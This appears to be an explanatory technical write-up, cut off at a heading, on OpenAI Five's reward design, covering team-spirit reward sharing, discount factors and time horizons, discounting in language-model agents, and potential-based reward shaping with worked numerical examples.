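To test the effect of τ, the team trained agents from scratch with different values and otherwise identical settings. The runs covered about a week of early training, with batches an eighth the size of Rerun's. They compared how many versions of the agent each run needed to reach a given TrueSkill rating. TrueSkill depends only on wins and losses, so the comparison is fair even though the agents were maximising different rewards.

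Below a rating of 125, the agent with τ = 0 learned fastest. By 150 and 175, the agent with τ = 0.5 had the largest advantage. This fits the idea that heroes should learn individual skills first, but the evidence is weak because the team could not repeat every experiment and the runs ended far below the rating of 254 reached by the version that beat OG. Berner and colleagues hypothesise that τ = 1 has an advantage late in training because it optimises the reward they cared about.

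Rerun overtook the final OpenAI Five with τ at 0.8, so an agent can reach that level without full reward sharing. It had a rating of 210 when the team began to raise τ from 0.3. No second run tested τ at 1.0, so Rerun might have done better still with full sharing.

The agents' style of play doesn't clearly show the effect of team spirit either. The commentator Blitz, who had played against the June 2018 version, said that it felt "like five selfless players". Yet that version gave its supports unusually large amounts of early gold and experience, and only later versions concentrated resources on the strongest heroes, as human teams do. A higher team spirit should make heroes more willing to leave gold to a carry, but τ had already risen close to 1 in the 2018 schedule, so something else must have contributed to the change.

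### The Divine Rapier failure

Rerun also had a problem that the original agent had not. Divine Rapier is a valuable item that drops when its holder dies, and any ally or enemy can pick it up. When Rerun's heroes began to use it, their skill against reference opponents and their reward per game both fell. The team repeated the experiment with the item banned, and TrueSkill kept improving.

The original agent received Divine Rapier in a surgery on 28 November 2018, after the team had raised τ to 1. Rerun had the item from the beginning, when τ was low. Berner and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an expensive item changing hands makes the reward in a game vary more, so the agent can't learn a reliable value function.

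Full team spirit would remove only part of that variation. If a team-mate picks up the item, the gains move from one hero to another and the team's average reward may hardly change. If an enemy picks it up, the advantage moves to the other team, and sharing rewards within a team doesn't remove that variation. The original agent was also much more skilled by November 2018 than Rerun was at the start, and skilled heroes may have dropped the item less often. Adding the item to a skilled agent with a low τ would help to separate the two explanations.

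Reward and TrueSkill fell together, which points to a failure of learning. The agent had not found a way to earn more reward while winning less. In ordinary self-play, the average reward after the subtraction is always zero, so the fall in reward must come from games against other opponents or from rewards before the correction. Berner and colleagues do not specify which.

### Research since 2025 on individual and team reward

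Pais (2026), in *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry*, later compared individual and shared rewards in a smaller game. The study trained teams of five in SMACv2, a set of short StarCraft battles against the game's built-in opponent. In one group, each unit received a share of the team's reward according to the damage it had done. In the other, every unit received the team average, which corresponds to τ = 1. After 4 million steps, the agents with individual reward won 48% of their battles and those with shared reward won 39%. This gap may be due to chance, because the win rates of the three runs with individual reward had a standard deviation of 18 points.

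The difference was clearer when Pais hid each unit's type from the unit itself. Agents trained with individual reward then won 39% of their games and those trained with shared reward won 24%, with standard deviations of 2 and 7 points. Training was short and all the agents were still fairly weak, so the result supports OpenAI's finding about early training but does not test its hypothesis about late training.

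Pais also trained 48 agents in a larger game called Tribal Village. The agents with individual reward reached 74% of the return of a hand-written script, and those with shared reward reached 58%. Both groups won 84.4% of their 64 test games. Individual reward produced a higher score without more wins, though the comparison used one selected version of each agent.

The number of agents also matters. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) compares individual and shared rewards for teams of simulated drones. When the researchers varied how densely tasks were spread over the area, both rewards led to similar success rates, though individual reward gave steadier results. When they scaled the problem up, individual reward did better. They attribute this to the difficulty of seeing one drone's contribution in a reward shared by many,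 which the calculation for five heroes also illustrates.

Other work shows that agents can learn well from a team reward alone. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training a group of language-model agents on one collective reward, without estimating what each agent contributed. It cites StarCraft experiments in which PPO with only a team reward matched methods that estimate each agent's contribution. All the methods in those experiments learned from a shared reward, however, so the experiments did not compare shared reward with individual reward.

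The closest parallel to team spirit is reward exchange, which *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested in games where individual and group interests conflict. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. For five agents, this is team spirit with s = 1 − 0.8τ. The paper tested mixes in which an agent weighted another's reward at a quarter, a half or three quarters of its own.

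In a team of five, those mixes correspond to τ of about 0.63, 0.83 and 0.94, so the 0.8 that Rerun reached is close to the middle value. Guo and colleagues describe the aim as sharing enough reward to get good results for the group while keeping a signal for each individual. One of their games, Clean Up, shows why some sharing is needed. Players earn reward by collecting apples, but the apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river, so a player that receives only its own reward does better to leave the cleaning to others.

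## How the discount factor sets the agent's time horizon

After the corrections for opponents, game time and team-mates, each hero has one reward per time step. The agent still has to weigh rewards that arrive at different times, such as the gold from a creep now, a tower in five minutes and a win in half an hour. The discount factor γ sets their relative weights, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ in the return. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 every reward counts in full.

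### Horizon and half-life

OpenAI Five's γ was always so close to 1 that it is easier to interpret as a length of game time. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Its return is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …, where everything after the first term equals γS. So S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9997, the return is the same as the sum of about 3,333 undiscounted rewards.

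Berner and colleagues multiply this number of steps by the length of a step, T, to get the horizon:

H = T/(1 − γ)

At 0.133 seconds per step, 3,333 steps last 444 seconds. The same γ gives a different horizon in seconds if the step length changes. If OpenAI Five had acted on every frame instead of every fourth, γ = 0.9997 would have given a horizon of 111 seconds.

Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weight shrinks with delay. A reward one horizon away has about 37% of its full weight, and one three horizons away has about 5%. The half-life is the delay at which the weight falls to 50%. Solving γⁿ = 1/2 gives n = ln 2/(−ln γ) steps. When γ is close to 1, −ln γ is almost equal to 1 − γ, so the half-life is about 0.69 times the horizon.

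| γ | Horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward 20 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | 0.0000015% |
| 0.9993 | 3.2 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 0.18% |
| 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 6.7% |
| 0.99996 | 56 minutes | 39 minutes | 70% |

The last row is close to the one-hour horizon OpenAI used for an agent it rewarded only for winning. Small changes in γ have large effects in this range. Between the first row and the third, γ rises by less than 0.002, but the weight of a reward 20 minutes away grows by a factor of more than four million.

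Discounting discourages an agent from planning ahead, because any discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The name can be confusing, since a higher discount factor means less discounting. Raising γ toward 1 gives the agent more reason to follow plans whose rewards come late.

Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the effect of the discount factor γ with a choice between 10 points now and 200 points four steps later. The later reward is worth 200γ⁴. At γ = 0.4 that is 5.1, so the agent should take the 10 points. At γ = 0.5 it is 12.5, so the agent should wait.

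Raising γ also makes later losses count for more. In their other example, the agent can take 10 points now, or gain 50 after one step and lose 50 after two. The second option is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the agent discounts the gain too heavily for the second option to be worthwhile. Above it, the agent gives the later loss almost as much weight as the gain.

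### How OpenAI lengthened the horizon

OpenAI started its agents with short horizons and lengthened them during training. In 2018 it reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. Berner and colleagues give the later schedules as horizons, which determine the values of γ and the half-lives in the table.

| Agent | Horizon | γ | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 agent | 67 to 444 seconds | 0.998 to 0.9997 | 46 seconds to 5.1 minutes |
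| Final run | 60 to 840 seconds | 0.9978 to 0.99984 | 42 seconds to 9.7 minutes |
| Rerun | 180 to 360 seconds | 0.9993 to 0.9996 | 2.1 to 4.2 minutes |

A short horizon suits an unskilled agent, because what happens ten minutes after it acts depends mostly on the mistakes it makes in between. Distant rewards are therefore a poor measure of whether the action was good. The agent can learn instead from the gold and health it gains or loses within the next minute. But a short horizon only works with a shaped reward. With a 60-second horizon, an agent rewarded only for winning would have almost nothing to learn from until the last few minutes of a match.

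To test longer horizons, Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training copies of it with several different horizons. They started from a trained agent because they expected only highly skilled agents to plan far ahead. One copy stayed at 180 seconds to show the effect of extra training alone. They measured how often each copy beat the original agent. Copies with longer horizons won more often, up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains shrank as the horizon grew.

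The team concluded that the agent could learn which actions led to rewards 6 to 12 minutes later. The training data came in 34-second segments, so the value function had to pass information back across nearly 20 segments to link an action to a reward ten minutes later.

The longer horizon also changed what the agent was maximising. Gold from a creep arrives at once and keeps nearly all its weight at any horizon, while the reward for a distant win gains weight as γ rises. The copies with longer horizons therefore trained on a return that gave more weight to winning. They may have won more because they made better long-term plans, because gold had less relative weight in their training, or both.

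Rerun shows that a very long horizon was not necessary to reach OpenAI Five's level. OpenAI began to raise Rerun's horizon from 180 to 360 seconds on day 20, when Rerun's TrueSkill rating was 232, and never raised it above 360. Rerun still surpassed the final OpenAI Five, which had trained with a horizon of up to 840 seconds. Berner and colleagues list the increase from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that were "ultimately not important".

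They also believed that Rerun would have kept improving, partly because its horizon had not yet reached the planned 840 seconds. The two views are compatible, because an agent could beat the final OpenAI Five with a six-minute horizon and still get better with a longer one. The resumed-training experiment supports the idea that a longer horizon would have helped, but the diminishing returns suggest the gain would have been small.

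### Time weighting as a second discount

Like the discount factor, the time weighting favoured the near future, because it cut every reward except the win by 40% every ten minutes.

The combined effect is easy to calculate because both weights shrink exponentially. The time weighting on its own corresponds to a horizon of 10/(−ln 0.6) = 19.6 minutes, or about 1,175 seconds. The combined horizon H′ satisfies

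1/H′ = 1/H + 1/1,175

A 444-second horizon becomes about 322 seconds for gold and towers, and an 840-second horizon becomes about 490. OpenAI did not publish these figures, which come from combining the two formulas. Even with γ = 1, the horizon for gold would have been less than 20 minutes.

The reward for winning kept the full horizon in the 2019 version. The 2018 formula scaled that reward too, so under it the 322 seconds would have applied to every reward.

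Discounting also changes the earlier comparison between gold and the win. The table below shows how much gold, collected at a given minute, earns each hero as much reward as the coming win. It assumes that the match ends at minute 40 and that heroes share all their rewards equally.

| Minute | No discounting | 840-second horizon | 360-second horizon | 180-second horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,167 | 239 | 5 | under 1 |
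| 10 | 6,944 | 815 | 47 | under 1 |
| 20 | 11,574 | 2,774 | 413 | 15 |
| 30 | 19,290 | 9,443 | 3,643 | 688 |
| 40 | 32,150 | 32,150 | 32,150 | 32,150 |

With Rerun's final horizon of 360 seconds, the reward for a win 30 minutes away was worth about as much as the gold from one ranged creep. The difference between a certain win and a certain loss was only twice that. The reward for the result became large only in the last ten minutes or so, so Rerun must have learned its opening almost entirely from gold, experience, health and buildings. Rerun went on to beat the final OpenAI Five, so in the first part of the match those statistics must have been a good enough guide to winning.

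### Why γ stays below 1

A Dota 2 match always ends, so the return would be finite even at γ = 1, and a win would count in full from the first minute. But an undiscounted return is much harder to estimate.

One problem with a discount factor close to 1 is noise. Suppose the reward at each step varies randomly and independently with variance σ². The variance of the return is then σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1 − γ²), which is about 250σ² at γ = 0.998 and 1,667σ² at γ = 0.9997. At γ = 1, it is 20,000σ² for a match of 20,000 steps, so the agent would need about 12 times as much data as at γ = 0.9997 to measure the average return equally well. Real rewards are not independent, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but most of the added variation comes from events that the action being evaluated did not cause.

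OpenAI reduced this noise by relying heavily on the value function. To calculate how good an action had been, it gave most of the weight to the results of roughly the next 20 steps (less than three seconds of play) and used the value function's estimates for the rest.

That makes errors in the value function matter more, because they can spread back along the chain of estimates. If every step adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction, the total is 0.001/(1 − γ), which is 0.5 at γ = 0.998 and 3.3 at γ = 0.9997. Without discounting, the total could reach 20 over a whole match, four times the reward for winning.

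The estimates also keep changing as the agent learns, so its learning targets move. *Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) shows that a change in an estimate k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ in the current target. At 32 steps, the same change has 21 times as much effect with γ = 0.99 as with γ = 0.9.

Discounting can also act as a regulariser, a restriction that keeps a learner from fitting noise in its data. An agent with little experience of the distant future may make worse choices if it relies on its estimates of that future. A lower γ gives those estimates less weight, so the agent can earn a higher total reward even though it is maximising a more heavily discounted sum.

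Results from Samiei and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained agents to collect 40 items on a grid within 5,000 steps, using ten values of γ from 0.5 to 1. Judged by total reward collected, the best horizon was about 16 steps when the items lay close together and about 32 when they were spread out, both less than 1% of the step limit. Regularisation may not be the whole explanation, because the task had a time limit and an agent with γ = 1 has no reason to hurry.

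#### A collapse in NetHack

Performance can suffer when γ gets too close to 1. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play NetHack, a dungeon game in which a successful human run takes 10,000 to 100,000 turns. They rewarded the agents for revealing new parts of the map. With PPO, the algorithm OpenAI Five used, the agent's returns rose steadily as they increased γ up to 0.9995, but performance collapsed at higher values. They think the likely cause was the greater variance of the return estimates.

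The NetHack agent failed at a γ of 0.9995, which gives a horizon of 2,000 steps, whereas OpenAI Five trained with a horizon of 840 seconds, or 6,300 steps. The longest workable horizon therefore depends on the game and the training set-up. OpenAI raised the horizon gradually, on an agent that was already skilled, and averaged each update over one to three million time steps. Any of these may have helped, but neither team tested whether they did.

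Matthews and colleagues also tested a two-level agent, in which a controller chose how to combine five rewards, such as those for exploring, eating and finding better armour, and a second policy acted on that combination for up to 128 steps. Changing the controller's γ made little difference. Even with γ close to 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps, this agent did better than the ordinary PPO agent at 0.9995. The researchers concluded that it did better mainly because it explored more, although a common argument for two-level agents is that they help with long-term planning. Poor results in a long game may therefore have causes that a longer horizon does not fix.

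The effect of the discount factor also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adjust a parameter of an optimisation program while it ran. Some runs lasted much longer than others, and ordinary discounting made the results worse. Setting γ to 1 solved this for a method based on Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and picks the best one, but PPO had problems with variance at the same γ.

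#### Learning over several horizons

Che and colleagues tried to get the stability of a short horizon without giving up the long one. They trained four value networks together, with horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. Each network passes its learned features to the one with the next longer horizon, but errors in the longer-horizon network do not change the shorter-horizon ones. Only the 100-step network chooses actions, so the agent's objective stays the same.

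This agent did better than the standard version on 40 of 57 Atari games, though the typical gain was small, about 5% of the gap between random play and human play. To test whether the gain came from the extra capacity of four networks, the team also ran a version in which all four had the 100-step horizon. That version scored lower, as did a single network with the same total number of parameters, so the shorter horizons seem to have helped. But the longest horizon was only 100 steps, and the results may not carry over to horizons of several thousand.

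Samiei and colleagues instead let the agent learn how much to rely on each of several discount factors. On a sequence of three small grid tasks, its performance stayed close to that of the best single γ for each task. On the third task, it put most of its weight on poorly suited discount factors in about half the runs. It still found the main reward every time but collected the smaller ones less reliably.

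### Early wins and likely wins

As a side effect, discounting makes a reward for winning depend on when the win comes as well as whether it comes. Suppose one plan ends the match in 10 minutes with a 70% chance of winning, and another ends it in 20 minutes with an 80% chance. With 5 points for a win and −5 for a loss, their undiscounted values are 2 and 3, so the slower plan is better.

With an 840-second horizon, the values become 0.98 and 0.72, and the agent should choose the faster plan even though it is ten percentage points less likely to win. The agent would prefer the plan that wins more often only if the horizon were longer than about 25 minutes. For a team that expects to lose, discounting instead favors delay, because a later loss is penalized less than an early one.

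OpenAI Five's early play fits this pattern. Berner and colleagues report that it favoured large group fights over gathering resources for later. If it got ahead, it often won in under 20 minutes, but if it fell behind, it had no way to recover and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Later versions avoided fights and gathered resources when they were behind. The horizon grew over the same period, but so did the agent's general skill, and the team did not test which caused the change.

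A discounted prediction combines likelihood and timing in one number. OpenAI trained part of the network to predict whether a hero would help destroy a particular building, and discounted these predictions with a two-minute horizon. A value of 0.37 could mean that the hero was certain to help in two minutes or had a 37% chance of helping immediately. The separate estimate of the probability of winning was not discounted, so it could be read as an ordinary probability.

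*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows when discounting can change which policy is best. The reward is 1 at the end of an episode if the agent has reached its goal and 0 otherwise. If every episode lasts exactly N steps, discounting multiplies every policy's expected return by the same γᴺ, so the best policy stays the same. If episodes can end early, a success at step t is worth γᵗ, so a policy that succeeds quickly can have a higher expected return than one that succeeds more often.

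They also show how close to 1 γ has to be to keep this bias small. Let N be the largest possible number of steps, which they write as H, and let ξ be the bias the designer will tolerate. The expected discounted return is then within ξ of the probability of success for every policy if

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/N)

It follows that the policy with the highest discounted return has a success probability no more than ξ below the best possible.

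Suppose a Dota 2 match could last at most 20,000 steps. To keep the bias within one percentage point, γ would have to be at least 0.9999995, which means a horizon of about 74 hours. Even keeping it within ten points would require a horizon of about seven hours. With an 840-second horizon, the bound on the bias is 96 points, so it guarantees almost nothing.

The bound covers the worst case, in which some policies win at once and others only at the last moment. Real matches between strong teams vary less in length, so the actual loss is likely to be much smaller. Adalat and colleagues point out that in a game that always ends, a designer can remove the bias completely by setting γ to 1. The agent then has no preference between winning now and winning in half an hour, but the noise described above returns.

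### Discounting in language-model agents

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect in language models that use software to carry out tasks. It trained models of three sizes on AppWorld, a simulated set of applications, where one task is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms. A program checks the results, and the model earned a reward whenever it passed more of these checks, plus another for completing the whole task.

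They compared training with γ = 1 and γ = 0.95, which gives a horizon of 20 turns. The discounted models completed fewer tasks:

- with 4 billion parameters, 68.5% instead of 71.5%
- with 9 billion, 68.2% instead of 78.2%
- with 35 billion, 65.1% instead of 78.7%

Each figure is an average of three training runs. The difference for the smallest model is about as large as the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance. The other two differences are less likely to be.

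Ma and colleagues explain the loss as a "length tax". Adding a turn that changes nothing delays every later reward by one turn, so each is multiplied by γ once more. At γ = 0.95, this reduces their value by 5%. A turn spent looking up information carries the same penalty and passes no checks itself, but the model may need the information to do the task correctly. When all of a model's attempts at a task succeeded, the shortest attempt earned the most credit per turn in more than 90% of cases. With γ = 1, it would have done so in 5% to 16% of the same cases.

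The models learned to take fewer turns, and their performance fell most on tasks that needed many. The table gives the results for the 9-billion-parameter model.

| Tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Completed, γ = 1 | Completed, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

This model lost nearly seven percentage points on easy tasks. Ma and colleagues write that easy tasks were almost unaffected, which is true of the smallest model but not of this one.

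Part of the loss may come from the training method, which combined a discounted score for each turn with an undiscounted score for the whole attempt. At γ = 0.95, the two scores rewarded somewhat different behaviour. But GiGPO, another method the researchers tested, also did better without discounting at the two larger sizes, so the effect is not limited to their own method.

Most language-model training avoids the problem. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers commonly set γ to 1 because a model's answers have a limited length, and that nearly all methods learn from the full result of an attempt instead of from estimates of what will happen later. Errors in a value function therefore can't build up from one estimate to the next. OpenAI Five could not easily have trained this way, because data from the opening of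 a match would have been out of date by the end.

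## When added rewards leave the best strategy unchanged

The policy that earns the most shaped reward need not be the one that wins most often. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of added reward avoids this conflict. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, as a rough estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives, on top of the task's own reward,

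F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Dota 2, Φ might be a team's gold lead. The agent gains reward when the lead grows and loses it when the lead shrinks. By the theorem, the added reward does not change which policies are best. This holds for any Φ, even a misleading one, as long as Φ is zero once the game has ended.

### Why the added rewards cancel

Take a game that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to the final state s_T. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

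(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping, because everything cancels except the two ends:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Since Φ(s_T) is zero, the added rewards change the return by −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence the starting state, so this change is the same for every policy. A policy whose return is 0.1 below the best without shaping is also 0.1 below the best with it.

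The cancellation works for every possible sequence of states. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that it therefore also covers agents that see only part of the state, as in Dota 2.

A numerical example of this effect is a task with three states: A, B and the end. From A, the agent can finish immediately for 5 points or move to B for 0 points. From B, it can finish for 10 points. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials are 2 for A, 6 for B and 0 for the end.

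| Move | Task reward | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to end | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4 | 3.4 |
| B to end | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 | 4 |

Without shaping, finishing at once returns 5 and going through B returns 0.9 × 10 = 9. With shaping, finishing at once returns 3 and going through B returns 3.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7. Shaping lowers both returns by 2, the potential of A, so the route through B is still 4 points better.

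A potential of −20 for B would give the same returns. The move to B would then earn −20 and the move from B to the end would earn 30, for a discounted return of −20 + 0.9 × 30 = 7. The best policy stays the same, but an agent just starting to learn would lose 20 points the first time it tried the right move.

If the end had a potential of 50 instead of zero, finishing at once would return 3 + 0.9 × 50 = 48, and going through B would return 7 + 0.81 × 50 = 47.5. The best policy would change, because the 50 is discounted less the sooner the agent receives it. At γ = 1 the timing would not matter, but if a game had several endings with different potentials, the agent would still have a reason to aim for the ending with the highest potential.

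Researchers handle training time limits differently. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, write that the potential must also be zero when training cuts an episode short. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential there and accept a leftover of at most 4% of the largest potential after their limit of 324 steps. The right choice depends on whether the learning algorithm treats the cut-off as the end of the episode or estimates the rewards that would have followed.

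### The bicycle that rode in circles

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, around its starting point.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. The agent loses 1 point for each step between positions and earns 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. If it also gets a bonus of 3 for every step toward the goal, each such step earns a net 2 points, while a step back still loses only 1. Each trip back and forth then earns 1 point, so an agent that repeats it long enough earns more than it would by reaching the goal.

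With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, a step forward still earns the bonus of 3, but a step back now subtracts 3. Going back and forth loses 2 points, the same as without shaping.

Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of this kind to added rewards that were not potential-based. They also proved that if the designer doesn't know the task's dynamics or reward function, only a potential-based reward is certain to preserve the best policies.

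### How OpenAI's reward departs from the formula

Berner and colleagues write that they modelled their reward "loosely" on potential-based shaping, but its guarantees "do not apply here". They don't explain why, but the two formulas differ in several ways.

OpenAI's reward leaves out γ. It is the change in a score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), whereas the potential-based formula would subtract a further (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step, a small penalty for holding a high score. For a hero whose lead over its opponents is worth 20 points, with a horizon of 444 seconds, the penalty would be 0.006 points per step, or 2.7 points a minute. The heroes in the earlier farming example gained 3.2 points a minute, so the penalty would cancel most of that gain.

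OpenAI also didn't reset the score at the end of the match, so heroes kept their points. Under the potential-based formula, a hero with a 20-point lead would lose all 20 points when the match ended, whether its team won or lost. If the team won, the hero would also get 5 points for the victory, for a total of 5 − 20 = −15 at that moment. Together with the deductions during the match, this final deduction would cancel everything the hero had earned from statistics and leave only the reward for the result.

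The time weighting also departs from the theorem because OpenAI applied it to changes in the score instead of the score itself. A lead worth 10 points at the start of the match earns 6 if a team builds it at minute 10. Losing the same lead at minute 30 subtracts only 2.16, so the team keeps 3.84 points for a lead it no longer has. If OpenAI had weighted the score itself, the potential would have been 0.6^(t/10) × Φ(s), which a version of the theorem covers.

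Raising team spirit during training changed what each hero was trained to maximise, because OpenAI's rewards weren't potential-based before the heroes shared them. If every hero's reward had followed the potential-based formula, a weighted average of those rewards would have followed it too, with a potential equal to the average of the heroes' potentials under the same weights. Subtracting the opponents' average reward would also have preserved the formula.

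### What the agent maximises instead

If the reward is simply the rise in a score, the agent's return can be rewritten in terms of the score itself. The return is

G = (Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Here Φ(s₁) appears once with weight 1 and once with weight −γ, which leaves 1 − γ. Φ(s₂) appears with γ and −γ², which leaves γ(1 − γ). Collecting the terms gives

G = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) Φ(s_t), summed from t = 1

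The sum continues after the game ends, with the score frozen at its final value. The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the agent's future score, in which the near future counts most. The agent can't change Φ(s₀), so it maximises this discounted average.

A four-step game with γ = 0.9 and a starting score of 0 confirms the formula.

| Step | Score | Reward | Discounted reward | Weight in the average | Weight × score |
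|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | −1.62 | 0.081 | 0.243 |
| 4 and after | 6 | 3 | 2.187 | 0.729 | 4.374 |
| Total | | | 5.267 | 1 | 5.267 |

A plan that keeps the score at 0 until the last step and then jumps to 6 would return only 4.374. A plan that reaches 5 on the first step and stays there would return 5, so the agent should prefer it even though its final score is lower. At γ = 1, the rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, so only the final score matters.

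The formula also applies to OpenAI's reward if Φ is the running total of the reward a hero has received, after all the corrections. It has to be a running total because heroes kept their reward for gold after spending it. At the start of a 45-minute match, the final total has 4% of its full weight with an 840-second horizon and 0.06% with a 360-second horizon. Ten minutes before the end, the weights rise to 49% and 19%. For most of the match, the agent therefore had more to gain from being ahead over the next several minutes than from the final total.

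Even the final scoreboard isn't the same as the probability of winning. Take two policies at γ = 1, with 5 points for a win and −5 for a loss:

- The first wins 60% of its matches and ends with an average lead in statistics worth 2 points. Its expected return is 2 + 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 3.
- The second wins 55% and ends with an average lead worth 4 points. Its expected return is 4 + 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5 = 4.5.

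An agent trained on the rise in the score should choose the second policy, which wins less often. With potential-based shaping, the rewards based on game statistics cancel out, leaving a total reward of 1 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second.

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward at the same γ, however, so any bias toward quick wins remains.

### Several learning agents

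The theorem extends to games with several players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. If player i receives γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s) as an added reward, the return of each of its possible policies falls by the same amount, Φᵢ(s₀), whatever the other players do. Its gain from switching policies therefore stays the same. The game has the same Nash equilibria with and without the added rewards, even if every player has a different potential.

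With potential-based rewards, gold would add nothing to a hero's return over the whole match, so two teams would have no reason to farm peacefully, even if the opponents' rewards were not subtracted from their own.

The result doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Two heroes might each earn 5 points for attacking a tower together, 0 for attacking it alone, and 3 for farming, whatever the other does. Attacking together and farming together are both equilibria, because a hero that switches alone loses points. A potential that rises as the heroes approach the tower leaves both equilibria in place but may lead learning agents to the better one, while a badly chosen potential may lead them to the worse one.

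In *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman studied shaping among learning agents in another game where it matters which equilibrium the players reach. In a single round, each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both betrayed. When the same players meet repeatedly, lasting cooperation can be an equilibrium, but so can constant betrayal.

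The players may also never reach an equilibrium. In self-play, an agent's opponents change whenever the agent does, and the theorem compares only policies that stay fixed.

### The same best policy, a different course of learning

An agent spends most of its training far from the best policy, where added rewards can make a large difference. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this in 160 PPO training runs. Their agent had to cross a small grid to a goal in the opposite corner while seeing only nearby cells. In one task, a wall with a single opening blocked the way. In the other, the barrier was lava, which ended the episode if the agent stepped into it.

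They compared training without shaping to training with each of two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest open path. They also tested a naive bonus that rewarded the agent for getting closer in a straight line but didn't penalize it for moving away. The table shows results for an agent with a 7 by 7 cell view, using ten runs for each reward in each task. Early deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps.

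| Added reward | Final success, wall | Final success, lava | Early deaths, lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 23% |
| Straight-line potential | 97% | 61% | 53% |
| Shortest-path potential | 98% | 93% | 29% |
| Naive bonus | 0% | 0% | 8% |

The naive bonus failed in all 20 runs. An agent could earn about 2 points of discounted reward by moving back and forth between two cells, roughly as much as it could by reaching the goal.

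Both potentials preserve the best policy, but only the shortest-path one helped the agent cross the lava. Its advantage over no shaping was barely significant with the 7 by 7 view and clearer with a 5 by 5 view. The agent's main difficulty was finding the opening, and the straight-line distance doesn't account for the barrier.

The potential must be zero at the end of an episode, which helps explain the early deaths. Both potentials were negative everywhere else, so stepping into lava raised the potential to zero and earned a reward. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gave about 0.5 for a step into lava and at most 0.12 for a step toward the goal. Over a whole episode, the added rewards come to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, but an untrained agent hasn't yet learned what it gives up by dying.

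In the wall task with the smaller view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all 10 runs without shaping learned. The failed agents moved in loops. With a negative potential, the formula gives a small reward at every step, even for standing still, and this looked like the cause. Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential by 1 so that standing still brought a small penalty instead. Two of 10 runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

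#### Shifting the potential

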